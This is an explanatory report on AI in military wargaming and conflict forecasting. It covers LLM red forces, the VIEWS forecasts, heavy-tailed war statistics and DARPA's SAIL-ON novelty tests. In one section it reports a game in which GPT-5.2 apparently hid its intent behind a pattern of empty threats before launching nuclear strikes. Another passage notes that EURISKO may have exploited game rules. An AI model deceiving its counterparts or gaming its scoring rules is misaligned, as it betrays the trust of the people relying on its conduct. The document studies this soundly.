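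League and Dawson compare repeated runs of one model to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, because the average becomes very precise but stays wrong. Using several models helps when their biases differ, as they did on escalation, where 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models gave significantly different answers.

In one part of their benchmark, Jensen and colleagues asked eight language models whether a state should seek nuclear weapons. The 25 scenarios featured countries with a past motive or the technical means to do so, such as Iran, South Korea and Ukraine. All eight models almost always answered no. That may well be good advice, and the question asked for a recommendation, not a forecast. But India, Pakistan and North Korea all decided to build the bomb, and a red force run by any of these models would almost never make that choice.

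Jensen and colleagues also tested whether the menu kept the models from offering better ideas. They repeated a sample of questions with a "none of the above" option and asked for an alternative. The models chose this option in 40 of 136 answers. Two experts read the 40 proposals, and at least one of them matched 28 to the model's most frequent answer from the original menu. Most proposals combined listed options or added conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Offering to cooperate on certain conditions is standard diplomacy, though new combinations of known moves can surprise an enemy, as Iran's mine-carrying rockets might have.

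Free text does not guarantee originality either. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, regardless of earlier events in the game. The model was apparently repeating history instead of responding to the position on the map. To find out where this stops, they suggest starting from the historical record and changing the situation a little more each time. They expect a model with detailed information about the game to repeat history less.

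### The surprise on turn 19

The clearest surprise in these experiments came from one of Payne's games, in which GPT-5.2 played Gemini with a 20-turn limit. GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and often threatened more than it carried out. On turn 18 it made a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional attack. On turn 19 it chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, which the game's accident rule then escalated to all-out war.

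Gemini had just predicted a purely conventional attack. It cited GPT-5.2's consistent pattern of threats without action and expected its own nuclear superiority to deter a strike. In another game, it noted that such a record might hide a real attack but still did not predict one. Like the classifiers and the Israeli analysts, it interpreted new behaviour to fit the pattern it already had.

It is unclear whether GPT-5.2 planned the deception or only reacted to the deadline. This hardly matters to someone preparing against a real enemy, because the surprise worked either way. The strike was one of the game's available moves, so Gemini failed to foresee only its timing. Language models can evidently produce this kind of surprise, at least for each other. Experienced officers might have anticipated the strike, but no people played in these games.

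### Faithful or surprising

Armies usually want a model to play a particular country, and models change their behaviour depending on which country is named. In otherwise identical crises, the models in the benchmark chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when they acted for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States. A quarter of the expert-reviewed answers for China mentioned China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

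Some of these differences may be accurate. Pakistan, for example, does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But the models seem to rely heavily on countries' past statements and reputations, which would make them poorly suited to suggesting the behavior that would surprise planners most, such as North Korea holding back or China abandoning its policy.

Wolfe recommends making the enemy less predictable by writing a leader's personality into the prompt, with triggers such as a humiliation that sharply raises the leader's appetite for risk. This would probably satisfy the Russia experts and might well surprise the players. But because experts would supply the personality and triggers, the volatility would be the kind they already expect from Putin.

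Experts who grade a model's realism compare its moves with what they expect the enemy to do, so they are likely to give a truly new strategy a low mark. An Israeli panel grading a simulated Hamas in the summer of 2023 might have marked it down for carrying out the attack plan known as Jericho Wall. A better grading form would ask separately whether the plan could work and whether this enemy would try it. A plan that experts think could work but doubt the enemy would try is worth a closer look.

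### Asking for unusual plans

The simplest way for organisers to push a model away from its usual answers is to raise its temperature, a setting that controls how often it makes unlikely choices. If a choice has probability *p* at the standard temperature of 1, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). Suppose a model at temperature 1 would give the enemy a standard plan 90 per cent of the time, a less common one 9 per cent and a strange one 1 per cent. At temperature 2, those figures become about 70, 22 and 7 per cent.

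Raising a language model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, makes strange enemy plans more likely. It also produces more nonsense, because the setting applies to each word or part of a word, not to whole plans. Running more games at the standard temperature is safer. A plan that appears in 1 per cent of games has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 100 games. Neither method helps with a plan whose probability is practically zero.

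Organisers could also ask the model for a thousand plans, tell it to avoid the obvious ones, and discard near-duplicates. Most of the strange plans will be bad, so the difficult part is finding the few that would work. Huang and colleagues found that a language model cannot reliably identify those plans just by reading them.

### EURISKO's fleets

Machines that could test their strategies have found winning ones that people missed. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a national tournament of *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a game in which players design a fleet of spaceships within a budget and fight with it. He used EURISKO, a program that altered its designs, tried them in simulated battles and kept the rules of thumb that led to improvements. Lenat reviewed the results and steered the search.

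Most players in 1981 brought a modest number of large ships. EURISKO's fleet had nearly a hundred small, slow ones with many small weapons, and it won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat won again with a fleet that destroyed its own damaged ships so they would not slow the rest. He stopped competing after the organisers threatened to end the tournament if he won a third time.

EURISKO had not learned from records of human play, so it had no bias toward large ships. The game's complete rulebook also gave a clear result for any design, however odd. The ring attack in Go came from similar conditions. A language model that plays a political crisis in free text has neither advantage, because it starts with habits learned from people and its judge can only estimate what would happen.

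A program given a complete rulebook may exploit the rules instead of finding tactics that would work in reality. Sinking damaged ships to speed up a fleet may have been a sound tactic, or it may have worked only because of how the game calculated speed. Lenat also played a large part in the search. In a 1983 paper, he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit and the program 40 per cent, and wrote that neither could have won alone.

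### SCEPTER and the case for machine-made enemies

DARPA's SCEPTER programme (Strategic Chaos Engine for Planning, Tactics, Experimentation and Resiliency) applies this approach to military planning. It aims to have a program search huge numbers of possible plans in fast, simplified simulations, then check the promising ones in slower, more detailed simulators that the armed forces already trust. People would then review the results. The detailed check should remove many plans that exploit a flaw in the simple simulation, but it would also remove a good plan that relies on something the detailed simulator leaves out, such as a missile that flies twice its listed range.

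A language model could be a useful enemy in wargames without being more original than the best human planners. Garinet and Murphy (2026), in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, point out that many exercises use scripted enemies, so officers can learn to beat the exercise instead of an opponent who adapts. An ordinary language model that reacts to what officers do would be an improvement. Its plans may also be new to the officers even when they are common in its training text. For example, a captain who has never read about a particular siege can learn from an enemy that copies it.

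The case is weaker for senior staff who want to know what they have overlooked, because they have read many of the same books as the model. For them, a search like EURISKO's seems more promising wherever a simulator can score the results, as it can for a battle between fleets. No simulator can reliably score a government's decision to risk its own survival, and in October 2023 Israeli officers thought Hamas would not take that risk.

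## VIEWS: forecasting wars when the rare ones matter most

Researchers can score a forecast of war by waiting to see what happens, whereas a simulator can't reliably score a government's decision to go to war. The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University in Sweden, publishes new forecasts every month. It estimates how many people armed conflict will kill in each country, month by month, for up to three years ahead.

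VIEWS forecasts how deadly a conflict will be, not how anyone will fight it. It is not military software and doesn't find targets or recommend plans, but it is one of the few conflict-forecasting systems whose forecasts outsiders can check, which they can't do with Maven. According to PRIO's *Annual Narrative Project Report* (2026), the British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts for internal planning, though the VIEWS team rarely learns how. Canada's defence department and armed forces also launched a contest in which ten teams forecast conflict deaths from training data that VIEWS supplied. Håvard Hegre, who leads VIEWS, has trained NATO officials on it, according to The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict*.

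### From past deaths to a forecast

VIEWS tries to predict the death counts that the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) will later record. Its main forecasts cover "state-based" conflict, in which at least one side is a government. They leave out fighting between groups such as Mexican drug cartels. Gunnarsson (2026), in *UCDP*, reports that this kind of fighting killed about 14,500 people worldwide in 2025.

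The inputs include past violence, economic and social conditions, climate, geography and political institutions. Most of the models are collections of decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone died in fighting last month, and predicts from past cases with the same answers. Some VIEWS models average many trees, each built from a different sample of the data. Others build trees one after another, so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. VIEWS then combines the models' predictions in a weighted average.

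*Prediction of armed conflict* (Hegre, 2023) explains that some versions use two models. One estimates the probability that anyone will die, the other estimates how many will die if anyone does, and the forecast is the product of the two estimates. A 5 per cent chance of a conflict that would kill 400 people gives a forecast of 20 deaths, although the real number will probably be either zero or several hundred.

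### Why past violence dominates

In a project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, the VIEWS team calls UCDP's record of past conflict the most important driver of its forecasts. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) reports that HydraNet, another research group's model, used only the location and timing of violence in that record, with no political or economic data, and still beat the 2020 version of VIEWS on the main measure for all three types of violence tested.

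Forecasting systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when a war will begin. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*. Poverty and weak institutions make war more likely, but they change too slowly to indicate whether fighting will start in March or in October. Governments publish many statistics late, or only for the whole country, so records of violence are often the only data that are both detailed and quick to change. Wars also tend to recur in the same places, and past violence partly stands in for causes that nobody has measured, such as a local grudge or a well-armed militia.

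This reliance can make a forecast look like past violence spread over a wider area. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023, on a map divided into squares about 55 kilometres wide. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares, mostly in and around those that had been violent the year before. Only seven squares had that many deaths. A rival model, which looks for similarly shaped sequences of past violence, predicted eight such squares.

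Forecasting from past violence works reasonably well once a war is under way. In Hegre's 2023 evaluation, when VIEWS predicted 30 to 100 deaths in a country over a year, the real figure was between 30 and 200 in 90 per cent of cases. But he also wrote that VIEWS underpredicts the start of new conflicts. Corrado Scognamillo of the UN Development Programme, which uses VIEWS, told The Economist that his team finds three public models useful, but only where there is already strife. He considers all models unreliable for predicting new conflicts.

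### Forty-nine quiet months

Part of the trouble comes from how developers measure error. Hegre gives the example of a country that has 49 months without violence and then a month with 1,000 deaths. Suppose a model has no information that changes from month to month, so it must give the same number every time. The best number depends on the error that training minimises:

| Training minimises | Best monthly forecast | Total over 50 months |
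|---|---:|---:|
| Average absolute error | 0 | 0 |
| Average squared error | 20 | 1,000 |
| Average squared error of ln(deaths + 1) | 0.15 | about 7 |

A model trained on squared error learns to predict the mean, which is 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 deaths a month. That forecast gets the total right but is wrong in every month. Squared error also gives the largest wars enormous influence, because one error of 50,000 deaths counts as much as 25 million errors of ten deaths. Developers can reduce that influence by training on logarithms, as VIEWS did. The model then learns the mean of the logarithms, ln(1,001) ÷ 50 = 0.138, which converts back to e^0.138 − 1, or 0.15 deaths a month. Over 50 months, that adds up to about seven deaths instead of 1,000.

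Hegre suggests that the best prediction is a 98 per cent chance of no deaths in a month and a 2 per cent chance of 1,000. No single number can express this, because the average, 20 deaths a month, could also describe a steady insurgency. An insurgency calls for very different preparations from a quiet country with a small risk of disaster.

### The 2023/24 challenge

The VIEWS team therefore organised a contest for forecasts that assign a probability to every possible death toll. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes the 24 contributions, which came from thirteen teams. The teams forecast each of the years 2018 to 2023 using only data available by the previous October. They also forecast July 2024 to June 2025, before anyone knew the outcome.

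The main score, the continuous rank probability score (CRPS), compares the forecast's cumulative probabilities with what happened:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*x* ≥ *y*])² d*x*

Here *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability of *x* deaths or fewer, *y* is the actual number of deaths, and the bracketed term is 1 when *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If a forecast gives a 10 per cent chance of 100 deaths and a 90 per cent chance of none, and nobody dies, the score is 100 × 0.1² = 1. If 100 people die, the score is 100 × 0.9² = 81.

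The rule gives honest probabilities a better score, but the advantage is small when wars are rare. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of 100 deaths and otherwise there are none. A forecaster who always predicts zero gets an average score of 2, where lower is better. One who reports the exact risk gets 1.96, only 2 per cent better. One who overstates the risk as 10 per cent gets 2.6, worse than always predicting zero. A system that gives useful warnings could therefore score barely better than one that gives none, and an overcautious system could score worse.

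Two secondary scores are also of little use for judging forecasts of the largest wars. One groups all monthly tolls above 1,000 together, so it treats a forecast of 2,000 deaths like a forecast of 200,000. The other evaluates the range that should contain the result 90 per cent of the time, and a disaster with only a 2 per cent chance falls outside that range. Hegre and colleagues chose 90 per cent because the teams submitted at most 1,000 simulated outcomes per forecast, too few to locate the extremes reliably.

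They also scored some very simple methods, with these results for whole countries:

| Method | CRPS, 2018–2023 | CRPS, 2022 | CRPS, 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No deaths anywhere | 56.8 | 121.0 | 53.5 |
| Last known month continues | 158.2 | 131.0 | 679.0 |
| Any of the country's last 12 months may repeat | 49.4 | 124.0 | 50.4 |
| Any month from any country in the past 20 years may repeat | 56.2 | 120.3 | 52.7 |

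Forecasts that rely on the latest violence can miss the end of a war as well as the start. Treating a country's last 12 months as the range of possible outcomes did best on average, but in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, it did worse than predicting peace everywhere. Assuming that the last known month would continue failed badly in 2023, probably because that month was October 2022, near the end of the very deadly war in Ethiopia's Tigray region.

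According to PRIO, one of these simple benchmarks, Conflictology, led the rankings for the real forecasts by February 2025, both for countries and for smaller areas. The 12-month version can't predict a new war, because it gives a country with 12 quiet months a zero probability of violence. Two of the contributions had the same limitation. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024, preprint) describes one of them as "unable to predict the outbreak of conflicts" by construction. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model can foresee new wars.

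Mittermaier and colleagues, whose entry was among the closest challengers for smaller areas, found that their more complex models beat benchmarks based on past violence in almost all of the 2018–2023 tests, but by tiny margins. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of the map squares record any deaths in an average month, so most of the score comes from squares with no deaths. In a simulation, they found that such small margins probably reflect sizeable improvements in the places with fighting.

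### The forecast for 2026

In December 2025 PRIO published the ten countries or territories where VIEWS predicted the most state-based conflict deaths in 2026. Ukraine came first with 28,300, followed by Palestine/Israel with 7,700, Sudan with 4,300 and Pakistan with 2,000. The other six were Nigeria, Ethiopia, Somalia, Syria, Yemen and, in last place with 1,200, Burkina Faso. Iran was not on the list, so VIEWS must have predicted no more than about 1,200 deaths there.

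The rights group HRANA's *Day 38 of U.S. and Israeli Attacks on Iran* (2026) counts 3,597 deaths in Iran by 6 April, less than six weeks into the war. Of these, 1,221 were military, 1,665 civilian and 711 unclassified. Later that month, an Iranian state foundation gave a total of 3,468, according to ARY News' *Iran reports 3,468 dead in war with US, Israel* (2026). Both counts were made well before the preliminary peace deal in June, which came just over 15 weeks into the war, according to The Straits Times' *The costs of the Iran war* (2026). Lebanon was also missing from the forecast list, and preliminary UCDP figures on Our World in Data include at least 3,346 deaths from state-based conflict there in the first half of 2026.

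HRANA and UCDP count deaths differently, so the comparison is rough, but either total would have put Iran fourth on the VIEWS list, above Pakistan. Israel and Iran had also fought a 12-day war in June 2025, so another war between them was plausible. VIEWS might still have given Iran a small chance of a very deadly war, because the list ranks countries by their average forecasts, which would have hidden it.

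The forecasts also looked low for wars already under way. By the time of the forecast, UCDP had recorded 59,600 deaths in Ukraine in 2025, more than twice the number predicted for 2026. Some of the gap is justified, because the forecast allowed for the possibility of peace. For example, if a war is equally likely to kill 56,600 people or nobody, the average forecast is 28,300 deaths. PRIO adds that VIEWS tends to make conservative forecasts.

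PRIO calls the system's track record strong because VIEWS correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. Those results are hard to judge without knowing how many countries would have been right if someone had just repeated the previous year's list. The three or four countries VIEWS missed each year may also matter most to a user, since governments already know that Ukraine and Sudan are at war.

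### Heavy tails

War deaths have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme events are rare but still frequent enough to dominate the total or the average. From August 2024 to July 2025, 77 countries had at least one conflict death, according to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025). Ukraine had 57,166, nearly as many as the next five countries combined.

The simplest formula for such a pattern is

P(*X* > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^*α*, for *x* ≥ *m*

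where *X* is the number of deaths in a war, *m* is the smallest war that counts and *α* controls how quickly large wars become rare. A smaller *α* means a heavier tail. At *α* = 0.5, a toll ten times larger is still 32 per cent as likely to be exceeded, because (1/10)^0.5 = 0.32. That holds at every size. The table starts with wars of at least 1,000 deaths and compares this formula with an exponential one, which falls much faster. Both give the same chance of more than 10,000 deaths.

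| Chance of more than | Heavy tail, *α* = 0.5 | Exponential tail |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 deaths | 32% | 32% |
| 100,000 deaths | 10% | 0.0003% |
| 1 million deaths | 3.2% | practically zero |
| 10 million deaths | 1% | practically zero |

An analyst with records of only a dozen small wars could easily fit either formula to them, but the two formulas would lead to almost opposite advice about a very large war.

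The average also depends heavily on how large a war can get. With *α* = 0.5, half of all wars kill fewer than 4,000 people. But if the largest possible war kills 80 million, roughly the toll of the Second World War, the average is about 565,000. If a war could kill all 8 billion people alive, the average rises to about 5.7 million. Most of that higher average comes from the range between those two limits, where the records contain no wars.

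Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb dealt with this problem in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016), a study of wars over the past 2,000 years. They estimated *α* at around one half. With a value that low, the formula gives an infinite average, which is impossible for deaths because the world's population is finite. They therefore set the population as an upper limit, stretched the scale so that this limit lay at infinity, fitted the tail, and converted the result back. The average implied by the fitted tail, which Taleb calls a "shadow mean", includes wars larger than any that has happened, and it was more than three times the average of the recorded wars.

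The shadow mean relies partly on ancient death tolls, which are very uncertain, although Cirillo and Taleb checked that errors in them did not change the overall result. They also had to assume that the pattern among past wars continues up to wars that kill billions, and there is no data to test this. The average of recorded wars probably understates the true average, but the exact multiple is less certain.

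### Whether war is declining

Cirillo and Taleb were partly answering people who think war has become less dangerous. The best known is Steven Pinker, who argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has fallen over the long run, thanks in part to stronger states, trade and changing values. If he is right, a model that gives old wars as much weight as recent ones will overestimate the danger of future wars.

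The absence of a third world war since 1945 is weaker evidence for this than it might seem. If the two world wars in the century before 1945 reflected a 2 per cent chance each year, and that risk never changed, there would still be about a 19 per cent chance of going 81 years without another. Aaron Clauset made a much more careful version of this calculation in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), using wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He simulated histories in which the underlying risk stayed the same and found that long quiet periods like the one since 1945 were not unusual. The peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

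The record is too short to show whether the risk has changed, and a real improvement could be under way long before there is enough data to confirm it. In 2020, Cunen, Hjort and Nygård did find a change when they looked at more ordinary wars. Hegre reports that in their data the upper quartile, the toll that a quarter of wars exceed, fell from 63,545 deaths before about 1950 to 14,943 afterwards. Their finding is compatible with Clauset's, because an ordinary war can become less deadly while the chance of an enormous one stays the same.

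The most recent figures do not settle the argument either, because one year is a poor test of a long trend. There were 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, the most since 1946, and about 245,000 people died in organised violence of all kinds, according to Geo News' *World conflicts hit peak in 2025* (2026). That made it the third-deadliest year since the Cold War. For a planner, the safest reading is that a very large war might be less likely than it was in 1940, but nobody can say by how much.

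### What thirty years can leave out

UCDP's detailed data begin in 1989, so a model trained on them has less than four decades to learn from. An event with a 1 per cent chance each year has a 0.99³⁰ = 74 per cent chance of being absent from 30 years of data. An event with a 10 per cent yearly chance would still be absent about 4 per cent of the time. A model that learns only from frequencies could rate either event as impossible if it is absent from the data.

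Forecasters can partly get around this by pooling data from many countries. Thirty years of data on 190 countries contain 5,700 country-years, and many of those countries have had a war. But pooling works only if one country's history helps predict another's. It helps with civil wars in poor countries, of which there have been many, but much less with a war between two nuclear powers or a blockade of a major shipping route, because it adds almost no examples of these.

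### Alarms that are usually false

Even a very good detector of new wars would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of onsets and raises a false alarm in only 1 per cent of quiet months, while the risk of a new war in a given country is 0.1 per cent a month. In 100,000 country-months there would be 100 onsets, and the detector would catch 90. It would also raise 999 false alarms, 1 per cent of the 99,900 quiet months. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8 per cent, would be right.

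That is still a large improvement, since the alarm raises the estimated risk from 0.1 to 8 per cent. Across 190 countries it would sound about 25 times a year, and about two of those alarms would be correct. A ministry could respond to each alarm by assigning an analyst or updating an evacuation plan, but it could not mobilise an army 25 times a year, and trying would be dangerous. RYAN involved the same trade-off between the harm from missing a threat and the harm from acting on a false one. Scognamillo mentions another danger in The Economist: a government that sees a forecast of unrest may be tempted to crack down before anything has happened.

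If a second, equally accurate system also raised the alarm, the chance of war would rise to about 89 per cent, provided the two systems' errors were unrelated. Their errors are probably related if both systems learned from the same record of past violence.

### Rhombus Power and the invasion of Ukraine

Some companies report far better results. In 2024 the Associated Press reported that Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley company that works for US government agencies, had predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance with 80 per cent certainty. If so, it forecast the largest European war since 1945, a kind of prediction that users of the public systems consider unreliable.

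Outsiders can check very little of this. The invasion began on 24 February 2022, so the forecast would date from about late October 2021. No dated copy, exact wording or list of the company's other forecasts from that time appears to be public. The wording matters because Russia had been fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014, so "escalation" would have been much easier to predict correctly than an attack on Kyiv. The US government was becoming alarmed that autumn, and newspapers were reporting a Russian build-up by early November. Rhombus may have found the danger independently, or its data may have reflected the same build-up that officials were watching.

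A single success would be weak evidence of the system's accuracy, even with a dated copy of the prediction. When a reliable forecaster gives events an 80 per cent chance, about four in five of them should happen. A careless forecaster might give five crises an 80 per cent chance of becoming wars when only one does, and the public would probably hear only about that one. Russia had also massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, then withdrew many of them without invading. Rhombus's predictions for that spring, and for other tense borders, would be more informative than its best result.

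### Remedies for the size of a surprise

Full probability distributions are the most developed remedy. They show users the small chance of a disaster, which a single number hides, and Mittermaier and colleagues' results suggest they can also improve on simple extrapolation. But a distribution learned from past data can still leave out the extremes. If a forecast consists of 1,000 simulated outcomes, a disaster with a chance of 1 in 10,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in any of them.

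Conformal prediction is a way to make forecast ranges more trustworthy. Forecasters set aside some past cases, measure how far the model's predictions missed, and make the range wide enough to have covered, say, 90 per cent of those cases. This can be misleading for conflict because, as Hegre and colleagues note, 87 per cent of country-months have no deaths. Out of 1,000 cases, a method could reach 90 per cent by covering all 870 quiet ones and only 30 of the 130 violent ones. An adaptation that PRIO lists among its recent achievements deals with this by grouping cases by death toll and setting the range separately for each group. The group of largest wars still needs enough past examples, and coverage is guaranteed only if future cases resemble past ones, which may not be true if an enemy changes strategy.

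Extreme value theory concentrates on the largest events and ignores the rest. Analysts choose a high threshold *u* and study only how far events exceed it. For many kinds of data, the excess approximately follows

P(*X* − *u* > *y* | *X* > *u*) ≈ (1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

where *σ* sets the scale and *ξ* the heaviness of the tail. For example, take wars with more than 10,000 deaths, with *ξ* = 2 and *σ* = 20,000. The chance that such a war kills more than 100,000 people is (1 + 2 × 90,000/20,000)^(−1/2), or 32 per cent, as in the earlier table. Cirillo and Taleb used this theory on their stretched scale. Engineers use it to decide how high to build a flood barrier, and it is probably the best available tool for estimating sizes beyond the record. Its weakness is that a high threshold leaves few events to learn from, while a low one brings back the ordinary wars that the method was supposed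 to ignore.

Stress scenarios can be written without a historical record. In May 2026 ACAPS, which analyses humanitarian crises, asked about two dozen analysts how the conflict around Iran might develop by the end of the year. It combined their answers into four scenarios and tested these in a workshop (*Four scenarios for the regional conflict*, 2026). The analysts could include events that had never happened, which none of the statistical methods does by itself. But within weeks ACAPS had to update the scenarios because the United States and Iran had signed an agreement. Scenarios also cover only what somebody has thought of, like the table of explanations in the RYAN case.

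### What a death toll leaves out

The statistical methods can estimate how large a surprise might be, but they can't describe a strategy that nobody has used. If VIEWS, which forecasts numbers of deaths, gave a 2 per cent chance of more than 10,000 deaths in some country next year, that figure would cover invasion, siege, missile attack and every other way so many people might die. Training it on more wars could make the figure more accurate without separating those possibilities. Extreme value theory has the same limit, since it extrapolates from the sizes of past events to larger ones and uses no information about how the enemy fought.

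An estimate of size is still useful to a staff that can't foresee the method of attack. It gives them a reason to keep spare ammunition, hospital beds and troops that can move in any direction, like the central reserve that did best against an unexpected landing in the earlier example. It would not help them decide whether to watch the coast or the tunnels. To decide that, somebody has to imagine the attack or find the plan, and then take it seriously, which Israel's commanders failed to do before 7 October.

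## Testing with deliberate novelty: the DARPA and Navy experiments and US rules

Armed forces can test how software handles surprises before a war by letting a system learn one version of a simulated world, then changing something without warning and measuring how the system copes. DARPA ran a programme of such tests from 2019 to 2023 called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). The programme's web page, *SAIL-ON*, lists an enemy's surprise actions, changing weather and unfamiliar terrain among the conditions that troops commonly face and AI handles badly.

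### Detect, characterise, adapt

SAIL-ON required an agent, here meaning a program that chooses actions in a game or simulation, to detect that something was new, characterise it (work out what had changed) and adapt. For example, an agent that plans air raids might notice unexpected losses, conclude that enemy missiles now fly farther, and choose a longer route. According to Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, the agent had to do this without going offline to retrain.

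Their test platform uses Monopoly, and one of their examples shows why an agent must do more than detect a change. A player normally has to own both blue properties, Boardwalk and Park Place, before building houses on either. If the testers turn only Boardwalk lime green, it becomes a colour group of its own, and a good agent that owns it should take advantage by building without waiting to own Park Place. If they turn both properties lime green, the best strategy stays the same, so a good agent should ignore the change.

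Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, describe how a trial works. The agent and an ordinary "baseline" agent begin with familiar tasks. The testers introduce a change at a point that neither agent knows in advance, and both usually get worse. Two ratios measure how well the agent recovers:

reaction performance = agent's score after the change ÷ baseline's score before it

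task improvement = agent's score after the change ÷ (agent's score after + baseline's score after)

Suppose the baseline wins 80 per cent of games before the change and 20 per cent after it, while the agent wins 40 per cent after it. Reaction performance is 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5, so the agent performs half as well as the baseline did before the change. Task improvement is 40 ÷ (40 + 20) = 0.67, where 0.5 would mean the agent did no better than the baseline after the change.

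Holder and colleagues report that adapting well to a change did not directly depend on detecting it accurately. Some agents kept working because their method did not rely on the detail that had changed. Characterising a change also did little to help agents adapt to it. These findings are less reassuring for a decision-support system, because a commander acts on the system's description of the enemy and needs it to be right.

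### Eight levels of novelty

SAIL-ON's researchers sorted novelties into eight levels. Chadwick and colleagues, most of them at a Navy research centre in San Diego, illustrated the levels with a simulation called Scenario Zero. In it, an AI agent flies a fighter jet that must destroy an ammunition store while evading two nearby surface-to-air missile launchers.

| Group | Level | What is new | Example |
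|---|---|---|---|
| Single entities | 1. Objects | Things without goals | A civilian town near the target |
| | 2. Agents | Actors with goals | A launcher whose missiles fly farther |
| | 3. Actions | What other actors can do | A launcher that can move |
| Multiple entities | 4. Relations | Fixed relationships | A launcher placed in difficult terrain |
| | 5. Interactions | Behaviour that affects several entities | A launcher that moves towards the jet |
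| Complex phenomena | 6. Rules | Limits on everyone | A no-fire zone for both sides |
| | 7. Goals | What other actors want | Launchers that hunt the jet instead of guarding the store |
| | 8. Events | Changes that no actor directly caused | An enemy fighter that appears mid-mission |

A higher level is not necessarily harder to handle, and the boundaries between levels are loose. For example, the enemy fighter counts as an event, even though someone must have decided to send it. Real surprises can involve several levels at once. Before 7 October 2023, Israeli commanders were wrong about what Hamas wanted (level 7) and what its forces could do (levels 2 and 3).

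### Scenario Zero

At first the missiles' range is constant, and the agent completes its mission. When the testers increase the range, a missile shoots the jet down. The agent does not detect the change, so it keeps sending aircraft, and the enemy destroys those too.

Chadwick and colleagues propose three levels of difficulty. In each, the simulator draws the new range at random from a bell curve:

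| Setting | Mean range | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easy | 50 km | 2 km |
| Medium | 55 km | 2.5 km |
| Hard | 60 km | 3 km |

The curves overlap, so a range drawn at random from the "easy" curve would be longer than one drawn from the "medium" curve about 6 per cent of the time. The researchers began with fixed ranges of 50, 55 and 60 kilometres, which avoids this.

Even the hard setting is fairly mild. If the agent had expected a range of 50 kilometres, as in another of their examples, a range of 60 would be a 20 per cent increase. The missiles that Iran apparently fired at Diego Garcia were aimed at a target about twice as far away as their declared range. The difficulty also depends on the agent's route. A jet that normally passes 58 kilometres from the launcher would be safe in most medium trials and in danger in most hard ones, while a jet that passes at 70 kilometres would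 be almost unaffected in any of them. Holder and colleagues likewise found no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance.

The agent scores 1 if it destroys the target and loses no aircraft, 0.5 if it turns back safely, and 0 if it runs out of time or loses aircraft without destroying the target. The half point rewards caution, which seems right for an agent in unfamiliar conditions. But an agent that turned back every time would average 0.5, the same as one that won half its missions and lost aircraft in the rest. The scoring also treats a safe return as proof that the agent detected the novelty, though it might have turned back for another reason. It has no clear score for destroying the target but losing an aircraft, which is a common result in war.

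### HYDRA in the military simulators

A later experiment tested an agent that could revise its beliefs. In *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues adapted a planning system called HYDRA to missions like Scenario Zero, in which aircraft had to destroy a radar station defended by missiles. Each test campaign had 20 battles, and a new element appeared in a randomly chosen battle.

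After each battle, HYDRA compares the predicted result with the observed one and calculates an inconsistency score, in which a lost aircraft counts heavily. If the score passes a threshold, HYDRA searches for a better model of the world by changing one assumption at a time, such as extending the range of enemy missiles by one map square, and checking whether the revised model would have predicted what happened. It then plans the next mission using the change that best explains the result. In the simpler of two simulators, these revisions took 7 to 74 seconds on an ordinary Mac.

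The table shows results after the change in the more detailed simulator. The ordinary planner never revised its model.

| Change | Target destroyed: ordinary planner | Target destroyed: HYDRA | Aircraft survived: ordinary planner | Aircraft survived: HYDRA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Longer missile range | 0% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| Target harder to destroy | 0% | 64% | 100% | 93% |
| Severe weather | 0% | 71% | 100% | 100% |

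HYDRA clearly did better, but against longer-range missiles it mostly learned to save its aircraft and seldom completed the mission. If success means destroying the target, its task improvement for that change is 9 ÷ (9 + 0) = 1, a perfect score, while its reaction performance is only 0.09. If the baseline never succeeds, any agent that succeeds even once gets a perfect task improvement, so readers need both figures.

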